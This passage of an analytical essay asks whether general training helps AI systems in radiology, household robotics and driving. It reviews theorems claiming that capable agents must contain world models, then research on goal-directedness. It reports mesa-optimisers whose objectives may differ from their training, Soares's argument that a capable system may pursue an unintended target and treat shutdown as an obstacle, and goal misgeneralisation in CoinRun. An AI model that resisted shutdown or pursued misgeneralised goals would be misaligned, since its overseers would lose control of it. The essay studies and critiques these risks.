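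The trial compared radiologists who had the software with radiologists who did not, so it doesn't show that the software could work alone. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* tested a system alone on 249,402 past screenings from southern Denmark. The system's threshold was set to match the average sensitivity of the first radiologist to read each image. It flagged 1,166 of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with the radiologists' 1,252, but it flagged 126 of the later interval cancers, compared with their 39.

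The totals are almost identical by design, at 1,292 and 1,291, but the cancers are different, which is why a radiologist and a specialised network can do better together than either alone. The first count is somewhat unfair to the software because it includes only cancers that radiologists had caught.

Such software can also work reliably when its setting changes moderately. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that one system maintained its performance across five screening services with different populations and practices. Overall, it found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first radiologist, but it would also have recalled more women, 6.5 percent compared with 5.5 percent.

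Even in this controlled setting, the software cannot use some inputs. A related Danish study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, excluded 5.3 percent of 272,008 mammograms because they lacked adequate image data. A clinic can give such cases to a radiologist, who can also consider an old scar or a lump that the woman has mentioned. The clinic has time to do this because mammograms, unlike traffic scenes, can be read hours or days later.

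Screening therefore supports the opponents of the first step, who think that people can handle whatever a specialised system cannot. But it does not test whether a specialised system can replace general intelligence, because the radiologists still provide that intelligence.

### Robots in homes they have never seen

Robots work in surroundings that are not standardised the way X-ray views are. Cupboards, lighting and crockery differ between homes, and a robot trained in one laboratory often fails in another. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot to test whether they could learn from one another. A model trained on the pool usually controlled a laboratory's robot better than the laboratory's own model did if the laboratory had few recordings. For laboratories with plenty of recordings, a small model gained nothing from the pool, and only a much larger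 one did better.

Physical Intelligence, a US start-up, has taken this approach furthest into homes. Its *vision-language-action models* are networks trained first on images and text, then to turn camera views and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The first, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data covering 68 tasks and seven robot configurations, according to *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). The company acknowledges that it tested π0 in surroundings close to those in the training data. It built the next model, π0.5, to work in homes the robot had never entered.

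The paper on that model, *π0.5* (2025), includes *ablations*, experiments in which researchers remove one ingredient, train the model again and measure what it loses. The target robot was a mobile one with arms. Besides recordings of such robots in many homes, the full model learned from three other sources, and the team removed them in turn:

- **Fixed robot arms in many environments.** Without these recordings, performance fell significantly on household tasks, and it also fell on tests with both familiar and unfamiliar objects.
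- **Various robots in laboratories, doing a wider range of tasks.** Removing these had much the same effect.
- **Images and text from the web.** Removing these made no significant difference to the household tasks overall. But the model became significantly worse at following instructions about kinds of object that were missing from its robot training, and worse at deciding what to do next in a longer job.

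General training therefore helped, but "general" has two meanings here. Most of the benefit came from breadth within one kind of work, such as handling objects with different robot arms in different kitchens. Broad knowledge of the world, which the second step of the five-step argument concerns, helped in fewer cases. For example, a robot that has never handled a colander can still fetch one if it has learned from the web what a colander looks like. Waymo similarly uses its vision-language model for hints about scenes that are rare in driving data.

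The successor, π0.7, appeared in April 2026. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model matched the company's fine-tuned specialist models on many tasks requiring dexterity. It also used unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a new robot for which there was no laundry-folding data. The company describes these results as the first signs of an ability to recombine skills from different tasks.

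This is stronger evidence of generalisation than anything in the Go or screening results. It is weaker evidence against specialised systems, because a fine-tuned specialist is usually a general model with extra training on one task. A fairer comparison would be with a system trained only to fold laundry, on as many hours of data as the general model used in total. Nobody has collected that much laundry data, which is one practical reason to build general models.

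The tests also measure ability more than reliability. By the rule of three, 100 attempts without a failure would show that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent. A rate just under that could still mean almost one failure a day for a robot that does 30 jobs daily. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* also cites earlier comparisons in which such models were overconfident on unfamiliar data, much as KataGo predicted a certain win just before it lost its ring of stones.

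### Whether openness explains the difference

Together, the three cases suggest that general training helps most where people control the inputs least. KataGo needs no knowledge from outside Go, and screening works well with a specialised network and a radiologist. Robots in unfamiliar homes benefit a good deal from other robots' data and somewhat from web data. In the robot experiments, web data helped most with objects that were new to the robot. This is the best evidence for the pattern, because the robot and training method were the same in both conditions.

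The comparison between fields is much less secure, partly because a model that loses a source of training data has less data as well as less variety. Having less data does not easily explain why removing web data harmed some abilities and spared others, but it could explain much of the harm from removing the other robots' recordings. A cleaner experiment would replace those recordings with an equal number of hours from the target robot.

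Model size also differs. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 combines a four-billion-parameter language model with 860 million parameters for movement. A larger network may generalise better regardless of its training data. In the Open X-Embodiment results, only the larger model benefited from the pooled data when a laboratory had plenty of its own. Physical Intelligence gives most of the credit for π0.7 to how it trained the model, including more detailed instructions, so some of the progress since π0.5 may have little to do with broader data.

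The most serious rival explanation is a shortage of task-specific data. KataGo can generate as many games as its computing power allows, and screening programmes hold hundreds of thousands of mammograms with known outcomes. Household robots have little data on their own task, which may be the only reason they benefit from general data. If so, the benefit should shrink as companies record more housework, even though homes will stay as unpredictable as they are now.

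Driving could help show whether general training is useful because data is scarce or because the environment is open, since driving has an open environment and plenty of data. At an average of 20 mph, the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver amount to about 13.6 million hours, more than 1,000 times the robot data behind π0. If general training helps because data is scarce, Gemini's knowledge should add little to Waymo's driving. If it helps because the environment is open, that knowledge should still be useful in rare scenes. Waymo could test this by running its software through the same simulated scenes with and without the vision-language model's output and counting the failures.

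## Proofs that capable agents must contain world models, 2024 to 2026

Experiments can show whether broad knowledge helps a particular system. Since 2024, several researchers have tried to prove the stronger claim that any system that performs well enough must contain a model of its surroundings, however its developers built it. If such a proof covered driving, it would do much to settle the second step of the five-step argument without any crash data.

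These researchers call any system that chooses actions an *agent*. Its *policy* is the rule that turns its observations, and sometimes a stated goal, into an action.

### Two older positions

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*, the theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator can make the outcome vary as little as possible by always responding to each state of the system in the same way. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed response as a model. The result is much weaker than the claim people often cite it for, that control requires a model.

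But the response can be the same in every state. A parking brake holds a car still on any hill by always doing the same thing, so it is a perfect regulator in this sense even though it contains no information about hills.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a more careful version. A device regulates its environment exactly when an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about that environment that change with new evidence much as a Bayesian reasoner's would. The observer doesn't have to adopt this interpretation, and a simpler one may be more useful. The environment in the interpretation can also differ from the real one, as long as the device would succeed in it.

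Rodney Brooks took the opposite position in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". He proposed that the world is its own best model, so a robot that can look again doesn't need to store a description of it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner can bump into a chair leg, turn and carry on without a map of the room. Richens and his co-authors think that progress in AI has largely supported Brooks's view, because agents trained without an explicit world model now handle a wide range of tasks.

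Such agents may still contain a model that nobody designed. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use "world model" loosely, for anything from a separate simulator to information implicit in a policy. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, mention a network that other researchers trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. The network represented the board position internally. When the researchers altered this representation, the network predicted moves that were legal in the altered position, even for positions unlike any in its training.

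The recent theorems concern implicit models of this kind. They are about how much someone could learn about the world purely from how a successful agent acts.

### Robustness to change requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt consider an agent with one task and measure its success by a number called the *utility*. The agent's *regret* is the amount by which its average utility falls short of the best possible. They change the environment by intervening on its variables, tell the agent what they changed, and let it choose again without further training. They prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of these distributional shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment.

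The proof is a procedure for extracting the model, illustrated here with an invented example. Suppose software decides every evening whether a robotaxi fleet may use a mountain road the next morning. It scores 1 for closing an icy road or opening a clear one, and 0 otherwise. The road ices over on 30 percent of freezing nights. Researchers who don't know this figure can find it as follows.

They tell the software that the night will be freezing, and it opens the road, because ice is less likely than not. They then add that a water main will burst with probability *f*, which would certainly ice the road, and gradually raise *f*. The total probability of ice is *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.3, which reaches 50 percent when *f* is 2/7, or about 29 percent. If the software is optimal, it switches to closing the road at that point. From the value of *f* at the switch, the researchers can calculate the probability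 of ice without a burst main, which is (0.5 − *f*)/(1 − *f*) = 0.3.

They can repeat the procedure for a mild night. If the switch comes at a different value of *f*, temperature affects ice. They can also tell the software that somebody has warmed the thermometer but not the road. A system that had learned only that low readings go with ice would then make mistakes. To stay optimal, a system must distinguish the cause of the ice from the thermometer reading that predicts it.

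To respond well to changes in the causes of success, an agent must also take account of how those causes work, and of how their own causes work in turn. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that the agent must eventually have learned the causal structure of everything upstream of the utility.

If the agent is optimal under every shift, the extracted model is exact in almost all environments. If the agent has a small regret, the model's errors grow in proportion to that regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well under any such shift. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. To treat these patients well without experimenting on them,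 the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

### What the causal theorem leaves out

The extracted model covers only the variables that causally affect the task's success, called the *ancestors* of the utility. The software for the mountain road, for example, needs no model of the stock market. The model can still be broad in an open environment, where success can depend on long chains of causes. Whether a cup match goes to extra time affects when a crowd fills the street, which affects whether a car gets through safely.

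A car that can always see the crowd can slow down without any information about football. The theorem requires more because Richens and Everitt count losing an input as one of the shifts. If the car must do as well as possible even when it can't see the street and knows only that the match is in extra time, it must encode the connection between the match and the crowd. How much of the world a driving system must model therefore depends on how much it must infer rather than see.

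The theorem also applies to rare events, since a shift can make a rare event common. If an agent has to perform well after being told that officers will direct traffic at every junction tomorrow, it must encode how traffic responds to officers, even if it rarely encountered one in training. This is a very demanding standard of robustness, and Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent that handles fewer shifts may have learned less.

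The proof also covers only decisions that don't change the environment in ways that affect the outcome. Closing the mountain road doesn't melt the ice, and labelling a scan doesn't change the patient's disease. The 2024 theorem does not apply to a car in traffic, because other drivers react to what the car does. When it brakes, the driver behind brakes too, and when it edges into a lane, others make room or refuse to.

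Richens and Everitt made this restriction mainly to simplify their proof, and expected that others could remove it. Ceriscioli and Mohan removed it in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), using the example of a driverless car that affects the traffic around it. This early version of their result requires that the agent make a single decision, that its policy be optimal under every shift, and that the researcher already know the utility and which variables are directly connected to the decision. The procedure also doesn't recover the direct effects of the agent's own action, such as how a car responds to its brakes. Their later paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), applies the result to sequences of decisions by an agent that sees only part of its environment. This is much closer to driving, although no real car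 is robust to every shift.

### Competence at many goals requires a predictive model

In 2025, Richens and colleagues instead kept the environment fixed and varied the agent's goals. Handling new goals in a familiar environment is *task generalisation*, while handling changes to the environment is *domain generalisation*.

Their environment has a finite number of states and actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always observes the true state and can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these *transition probabilities*.

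A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose *depth*, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in it. A goal may also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

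The proof extracts one transition probability at a time, such as how likely a car is to skid if it brakes hard at a certain wet bend.

1. They give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It must brake hard at the bend 50 times, and either skid at most *r* times or skid more than *r* times. Its first action, such as switching on the left or right indicator, commits it to one alternative.
2. They record which alternative it chooses, and repeat the question for every *r* from 0 to 50.
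3. They find the value of *r* at which the agent switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*". If the agent is optimal, this is the median number of skids in 50 attempts.
4. They divide by 50 to estimate the probability of a skid.

The agent cannot change how slippery the road is, so its best strategy is to choose the likelier alternative. If the true probability is 30 percent, an optimal agent switches at 15, which gives the correct estimate. An agent with a failure rate of 20 percent may choose the less likely alternative when the two are close. It might switch at 14 instead, which gives an estimate of 28 percent, but the error can't be larger than that. Even a fairly unreliable agent's choices therefore reveal a good deal about the probability.

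### The error bound and rare events

If *P* is the true transition probability, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for braking at the bend and one for the outcome, and the first action uses one more. A goal of depth 101 therefore contains 50 attempts. For an optimal agent, δ is 0 and the bound is the standard deviation of the share of skids in 50 attempts.

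If *P* is 0.5, the error is at most 0.07, so the estimate must lie between 0.43 and 0.57, which is close enough to be useful. If *P* is 0.001, the error is at most 0.0045, but that is over four times the probability itself, so the agent might act as though the event never happens. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with a limited depth or an imperfect success rate need not learn rare transitions.

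To guarantee an estimate within 50% of the true value when *P* is 0.001, the agent would have to master goals with about 8,000 sub-goals. If each step is a mile of driving and a car meets the event once every 10 million miles, the goals would need about 80 million sub-goals. The theorem is therefore weakest for rare events, where the dispute about driving is most intense. A car may have learned about such events, but competence at ordinary goals doesn't prove it.

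By contrast, an agent that fails often must still learn the common transitions if its goals are long enough. With a failure rate of 90 percent, a goal depth of 1,001 gives the same error bound of 0.07 for an event with a probability of 0.5.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on recordings of random actions and gave some agents longer recordings than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 4 percent. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on good performance at every goal, though the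 test environment was very small.

A further theorem exempts *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. Such an agent can be optimal if it has learned which action is most likely to work, even if it has no estimate of how likely, so nobody can recover even rough transition probabilities from its policy. This exemption could cover Brooks's simplest robots but probably not a self-driving car, because a planner that makes ten decisions a second and looks five seconds ahead is planning over 50 steps.

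### New goals and new environments

Task generalisation requires less causal knowledge than domain generalisation. If a pedestrian signal turns green and people start to cross within the same time step, an agent with perfect transition probabilities can predict how often the two happen together. That is enough for any goal as long as the street keeps working the same way. But the same probabilities fit both a world where the signal makes people walk and a world where the people trigger the signal. If the signal breaks, the agent needs to know which is true.

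This matters for driving because a robotaxi's surroundings vary much more than its goals. Police officers override traffic lights, road crews move lanes and floods cover roads, while passengers ask only to be taken to an address. The domain theorems are therefore more relevant to driving, and they set the higher standard.

### Extensions in 2026

The 2025 proof assumed that the agent observes everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. If the agent can act at random, its failure rate must be below one half for the result to hold. This is because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible probability of success, even though its choices reveal nothing.

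In the extension to partial observation, Cifuentes states goals in terms of the true state of the world rather than what the agent observes, so an agent can achieve a goal without detecting that it has done so. The proof applies even to an agent that observes nothing useful. Such an agent chooses the likelier alternative with its first action, then moves at random until it has made all the required attempts. Random movement is enough only because there is no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail with such a penalty, and that it does fail in some environments if goals concern only observations.

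Cifuentes also showed that an agent without randomness needs much simpler goals than the original proof used. Researchers can let it choose between skidding in a single attempt and avoiding a skid in a given number of attempts in a row. If the chance of a skid is 30 percent, the chance of three clean attempts in a row is 34 percent, and the chance of four is 24 percent. An optimal agent therefore prefers three clean attempts to one skid, but one skid to four clean attempts. From these two choices alone, researchers can infer that the probability of a skid is between 28 and 32 percent.

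In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaced the requirement of good performance at every goal with low average regret over a set of tests. The proof treats each test as a bet. If one side of a bet has a 75 percent chance of winning and the other 25 percent, an agent whose success rate is within 2 percent of the best possible must choose the better side at least 97 percent of the time. The agent's choices across many such bets reveal what it has learned, even when it can observe only part of its environment.

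Nayebi's result for fully observed environments concerns an average, as a safety record does. But Nayebi's average gives equal weight to every combination of state, action and next state, while a fleet's record weights situations by how often they occur. A car could therefore have an excellent record on the road and a poor average in Nayebi's sense.

Nayebi also found that, in general, the model's causal content is enough to predict what would happen if the car braked now, but not to determine whether braking would have avoided a collision that has already happened.

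Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, considered agents that must work out which environment they are in. Suppose a self-driving car is waiting at a green light and its camera shows nobody in the road. It should go if no officer is on duty, but wait if an officer who was directing traffic has just stepped behind a van. The current camera image is the same in both cases, so an agent that does well in both must hold something different in memory in each.

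Suppose the wrong choice loses 100 points, points are not discounted for delay, and the car always reaches the light and comes within 5 points of the best possible result in both cases. Their theorem then implies that someone who could inspect the car's memory at the light could tell the two cases apart at least 95 percent of the time. But remembering a hidden officer, which may also have been the problem behind Waymo's November recall, requires only a small part of a world model.

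### How much of the world a limited task requires

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with fewer abilities, in this case robots that carry out a limited set of instructions on a tabletop, such as picking up a red block. It proves that a robot that can carry out these instructions must contain a *partial* world model, covering the states and actions that the instructions involve. In the paper's experiments, planning with a partial model also earned higher rewards than planning with a full one, because the search covered fewer options and relied on fewer bad predictions.

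At the far end is an agent with a single fixed objective. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much its policy reveals. They assumed that nothing is known about the environment beforehand, and that the policy is optimal and never random. For *n* states and *m* actions, learning the policy provides exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment. (Here *n* is the number of states, not the depth of a goal.)

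In an environment the size of the 2025 experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy provides about one bit for every 41 of them. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 2,300 bits, but a full description takes nearly five million probabilities, so there is about one bit for every 2,150. Optimal behaviour on one objective therefore requires information about the world, but the amount per probability falls as the number of states grows.

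Nayebi concludes, consistent with both results, that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. How broad a world model an agent needs therefore depends on how varied its tasks are, and whether driving requires a broad one depends on the range of situations a driver has to handle.

### Which assumptions a car meets

No theorem in this group covers a robotaxi as it stands.

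| Theorem | Where a robotaxi fits | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | It has one task with a measurable result | Its actions change the road, and it does not handle every shift well |
| Ceriscioli and Mohan | Its actions may change the road | It is not close to optimal under every shift |
| Richens and colleagues | It plans over many steps | It accepts few kinds of goal, sees only part of the scene and cannot undo a crash |
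| Cifuentes | It may see only part of the scene | It accepts few kinds of goal, and passengers care how long the trip takes |
| Nayebi | Average performance is enough | Roads do not test every situation equally often |
| Harwood and colleagues | It can have a single objective | Its policy is not optimal, and it sees only part of the scene |

The main obstacle to applying the 2025 theorem to a robotaxi is the car's small range of goals. It accepts thousands of addresses, but every request is to reach a place safely. Passengers can't set the kind of goal the proof uses, such as skidding at most 15 times in 50 attempts. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also be enough for their proof, and ordinary driving does include some either-or choices. For example, a car's choice between a short route through a busy market and a longer one around it gives some information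 about how likely the car is to get through the market. But that choice only compares whole routes, and nobody has proved that such choices determine a detailed model of the street.

Open environments also violate a more basic assumption of the 2025 theorem, which requires a finite list of states with fixed probabilities. Nobody can list the situations on a city street in advance. Richens and colleagues conclude from this that if general competence requires an accurate model, and people or machines cannot learn an accurate model of an open world, then no agent can have guaranteed competence at long tasks there, and it will have to do some of its learning on the job. This supports restricting the operating domain as much as it supports building a more general system.

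### What the proofs mean for the second and third steps

The theorems give qualified support to the second step of the five-step argument. They make it hard to believe that a system could handle a very wide range of changes through reflexes alone. If a car responded well to every change in the causes of a safe trip, it would have to encode those causes, and some of them lie far beyond the road. But the theorems establish this only for a level of robustness that neither cars nor human drivers have. They set no minimum for how much of the world a car must model to achieve the reliability that companies sell, such as fewer injuries per million miles than an average driver.

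The proofs also don't show that the information must come from general training. A company could in principle get it from driving data, simulation or engineers. An explicit model can also be kept outside the car, as Waymo does with the world model it uses for simulation.

The same papers partly support the third step, from a wide model to general intelligence. Richens and Everitt show that a causal model built for one task contains enough information to pursue any other objective that depends on the same variables. Richens and colleagues similarly suggest that learning a set of simple tasks in an environment could, in principle, provide enough knowledge for every task there. A good enough model of a city's streets would therefore help a system follow a particular person or block an ambulance, as well as deliver a passenger.

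That kind of generality is limited to the modelled environment, so the usual objection to the third step still applies. It is also generality "in principle", because the theorems show only that the information is present. To perform a new task competently, the agent also needs a process that can read the information and plan with it, and it may lack one.

The word "contain" is also used in a weak sense. By the definition in the 2025 paper, a huge printed table listing the right first action for every either-or goal would contain a world model, since a researcher could calculate the transition probabilities from its entries. But the table would not predict anything or consider any plans. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. The proofs therefore don't support the fourth step, and evidence that a trained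 network plans has to come from examining the network itself.

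## When competence brings goals, and what risk follows, 2019 to 2026

The world-model proofs do not settle the fourth step of the five-step argument, that using a wide world model well requires pursuing goals. The fifth step, that pursuing goals raises alignment risk, depends on what the goals are and how far the system goes to achieve them. Dividing goal-directedness into parts makes both steps easier to judge, because a system can have some parts without the others.

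### The parts of goal-directedness

Richard Ngo, who doubted that Drexler's services would stay separate, lists six parts in *AGI safety from first principles*:

- **Self-awareness:** the system represents itself as part of a world that its behaviour affects.
- **Planning:** it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
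- **Scale:** its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- **Coherence:** its parts all work towards the plan it has chosen.
- **Flexibility:** it changes the plan when circumstances change.

Each part is a matter of degree. Ngo's example is a GPS navigator, which is consequentialist to a limited extent because it routes people around congested roads, and has the other traits slightly or not at all. For products, *persistence* (whether a goal outlasts the task) also matters. A navigator stops routing when you arrive. Software that kept looking for ways to shorten your commute while you were at work would be more goal-directed, even if its plans were no more sophisticated.

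Ngo also distinguishes what designers select a system to do from what the system itself aims at. Evolution gave insects instincts that sustain complex societies, but the insects don't need to understand those societies. Similarly, a network trained to drive safely might learn many good responses without having any aim.

Ngo thinks training has to select for agency, which does not simply emerge from intelligence. A language model could learn to answer questions that no human can answer and still have none of the six traits. Ngo also gives the opposing argument that agents in complex environments usually do better when they consider the long-term effects of their actions, so training there selects for agency. City streets are complex in this way, but a driving system's actions rarely affect its task beyond a single trip.

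### Why varied environments favour search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how training might produce a planner that nobody designed. It calls a system an *optimiser* if the system searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The person who designed the bottle cap was an optimiser, but the cap is not, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for a way to do so. Training also searches through a network's possible settings, and it may find settings that make the network itself an optimiser, which the paper calls a *mesa-optimiser*. The network's objective may differ from the one its developers used in training.

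They use a simple model to argue that varied environments favour such networks. It measures optimisation in bits, and each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Suppose training supplies *P* bits and the environment contains *N* situations, each of which needs a different policy. Training can spend bits on ready-made responses, but has to divide them among all *N* situations. It can also spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search procedure that contributes *x* bits in whatever situation arises. Each situation then receives

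(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits, and training favours the value of *x* that makes this total largest.

As an invented example, let *P* be 10,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*². With two situations, the best design gets 1 bit from search and about 5,000 from ready-made responses. With 100 situations, it gets 50 bits from search and 75 from responses. With 200, it uses all of *P* for search.

The model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, but on the road a great many situations call for braking. An open environment may therefore not be the extreme case it appears to be, even though nobody can put a limit on *N*. Hubinger and colleagues say that their model makes many questionable assumptions.

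Hubinger and colleagues also discuss conditions that make learned search more or less likely, and driving has some of each. Pressure to compute quickly makes it less likely by favouring responses worked out during training, and a car has only a fraction of a second to choose its path. But a driving system also has to predict people, which means reasoning about how they pursue their aims, and it could reuse that machinery for its own choices. To make learned search less likely, Hubinger and colleagues suggest training each system on a narrower range of tasks and building many separate services, much as Drexler proposed.

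### A network that learned to plan

Ngo predicted that a system trained without an explicit world model would end up planning with an implicit one. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found this in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a figure pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. One bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's designers gave it no world model or search procedure. They trained it by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves, and it processes the board three times before each move.

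The investigation had three stages:

1. **Reading the plan.** The team trained *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers, on the 32 numbers that a layer of the network holds for each square. One probe predicted whether the figure would step onto the square later, and from which direction. The other predicted whether it would push a box off the square, and which way. Both did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network itself must have held much of this information.
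2. **Watching the plan form.** The predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes replaced a short route that turned out to be blocked. When the team made the figure stand still for five moves, the extra computation improved the plans.
3. **Changing the plan.** The team built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They then altered the network's internal numbers so that it represented the short route as one it would never take.

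In the third stage, the figure took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on which layer the team altered. Changes aimed at a box's route worked in 56 to 81 percent of attempts. Random changes of similar size succeeded in about 28 to 34 percent of attempts for the figure and 4 to 32 percent for the box. This stage matters most because a probe can detect information that a network holds but doesn't use.

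The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn to plan as it becomes competent, without anyone intending it. The evidence that the network also evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mostly of selected examples. Sokoban is much simpler than a street, because the whole board is visible and nothing happens by chance. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second kind of network and a second game, but they leave open whether this holds for networks and environments in general.

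The network also plans only within the puzzle. It considers many sequences of moves and adapts them, but it has learned only from the grid and has no goal beyond placing the last box. So a system can learn to plan, as predicted in the fourth step, and still lack most of what makes goals dangerous.

### Long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues that goals become harder to avoid as tasks get longer. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense: a system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long projects in a surprising world run into obstacles all the time, so Soares finds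 it almost tautological that any system that reliably completes them must keep returning to its target.

More worryingly, he then claims that the target need not be the one the developers trained the system to pursue, and that an attempt to shut the system down is just another obstacle to reaching that target.

A critical reviewer, writing below the essay, accepts that long-range competence and wanting go together but denies that disaster has to follow. The reviewer suggests three ways to avoid it: a system could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other aims; developers might build a system whose wanting doesn't extend to resisting them; or people could decline to build such systems. The reviewer concedes that all three approaches face plenty of challenges, but objects that Soares discusses none of them.

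By Soares's definition, a robotaxi that finds a way around a closed street wants to reach the address. It gets past obstacles such as roadworks and slow lorries by steering and braking. A recall would also keep it from its destination, but it can't prevent a recall by steering and braking, and its task doesn't require it to know what a recall is. The argument is much stronger for an AI agent that works on a project for weeks with access to email, money and its own code.

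In an older argument, goals follow from rationality. Suppose a car prefers the market route to the ring road, the ring road to the river road, and the river road to the market route. It could keep switching routes and never arrive. *Coherence arguments* show that a system that avoids every such self-defeating pattern must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of something. Some people inferred that a sufficiently intelligent AI system would have to be goal-directed.

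Rohin Shah, who summarised Drexler's report, rejected that inference. He argued that a program, however intelligent, can select actions without searching for those with the best consequences. His position fits Drexler's view that a service can use broad knowledge for a bounded job. Ngo adds that practically any behaviour maximises some function, so the arguments predict very little. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that the arguments do at least describe a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

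Shah also thought that advanced systems would probably be goal-directed by default, for economic reasons, so the two positions overlap, but he argued that people could look for alternatives. The coherence arguments also don't require a system's preferences to cover any minimum range of outcomes. A car that ranks routes consistently meets their conditions with no preference about what happens after the trip.

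### The coin at the end of the level

A narrow system can learn the wrong goal even when its developers reward exactly what they want. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the team moved it elsewhere, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

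In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A program that only moved or jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50 percent, because the coin was often in its path. The agent's small advantage may come entirely from being better at staying alive.

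Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end, where the coin had always been. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. In another game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and it trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it treated collecting them as a goal in itself, going out of its way to get them all before opening the last chest, although it could use only half.

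In this kind of failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its developers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with capability failure, in which the system stops doing anything sensible. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable system can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes, while an incapable one only has accidents.

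The known remedies worked well in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary method, in which an agent explores new levels without rewards and identifies goals that would fit its training. After a person chose between two candidate goals, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels.

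The first two remedies depend on knowing what to vary. The need to move the coin is obvious afterwards, but nobody can list every coincidence in millions of miles of driving. For example, if following the vehicle ahead nearly always keeps a car in an open lane, a driving system might learn to follow vehicles rather than to stay in open lanes. It might then skilfully follow a works truck into a coned-off lane.

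Waymo's recall documents do not show whether anything like this happened. Failing to recognise a construction zone is a failure of capability. Giving too much weight to another hazard looks more like a wrong goal, but if engineers set that weight, the fault is in what they specified rather than what the system learned.

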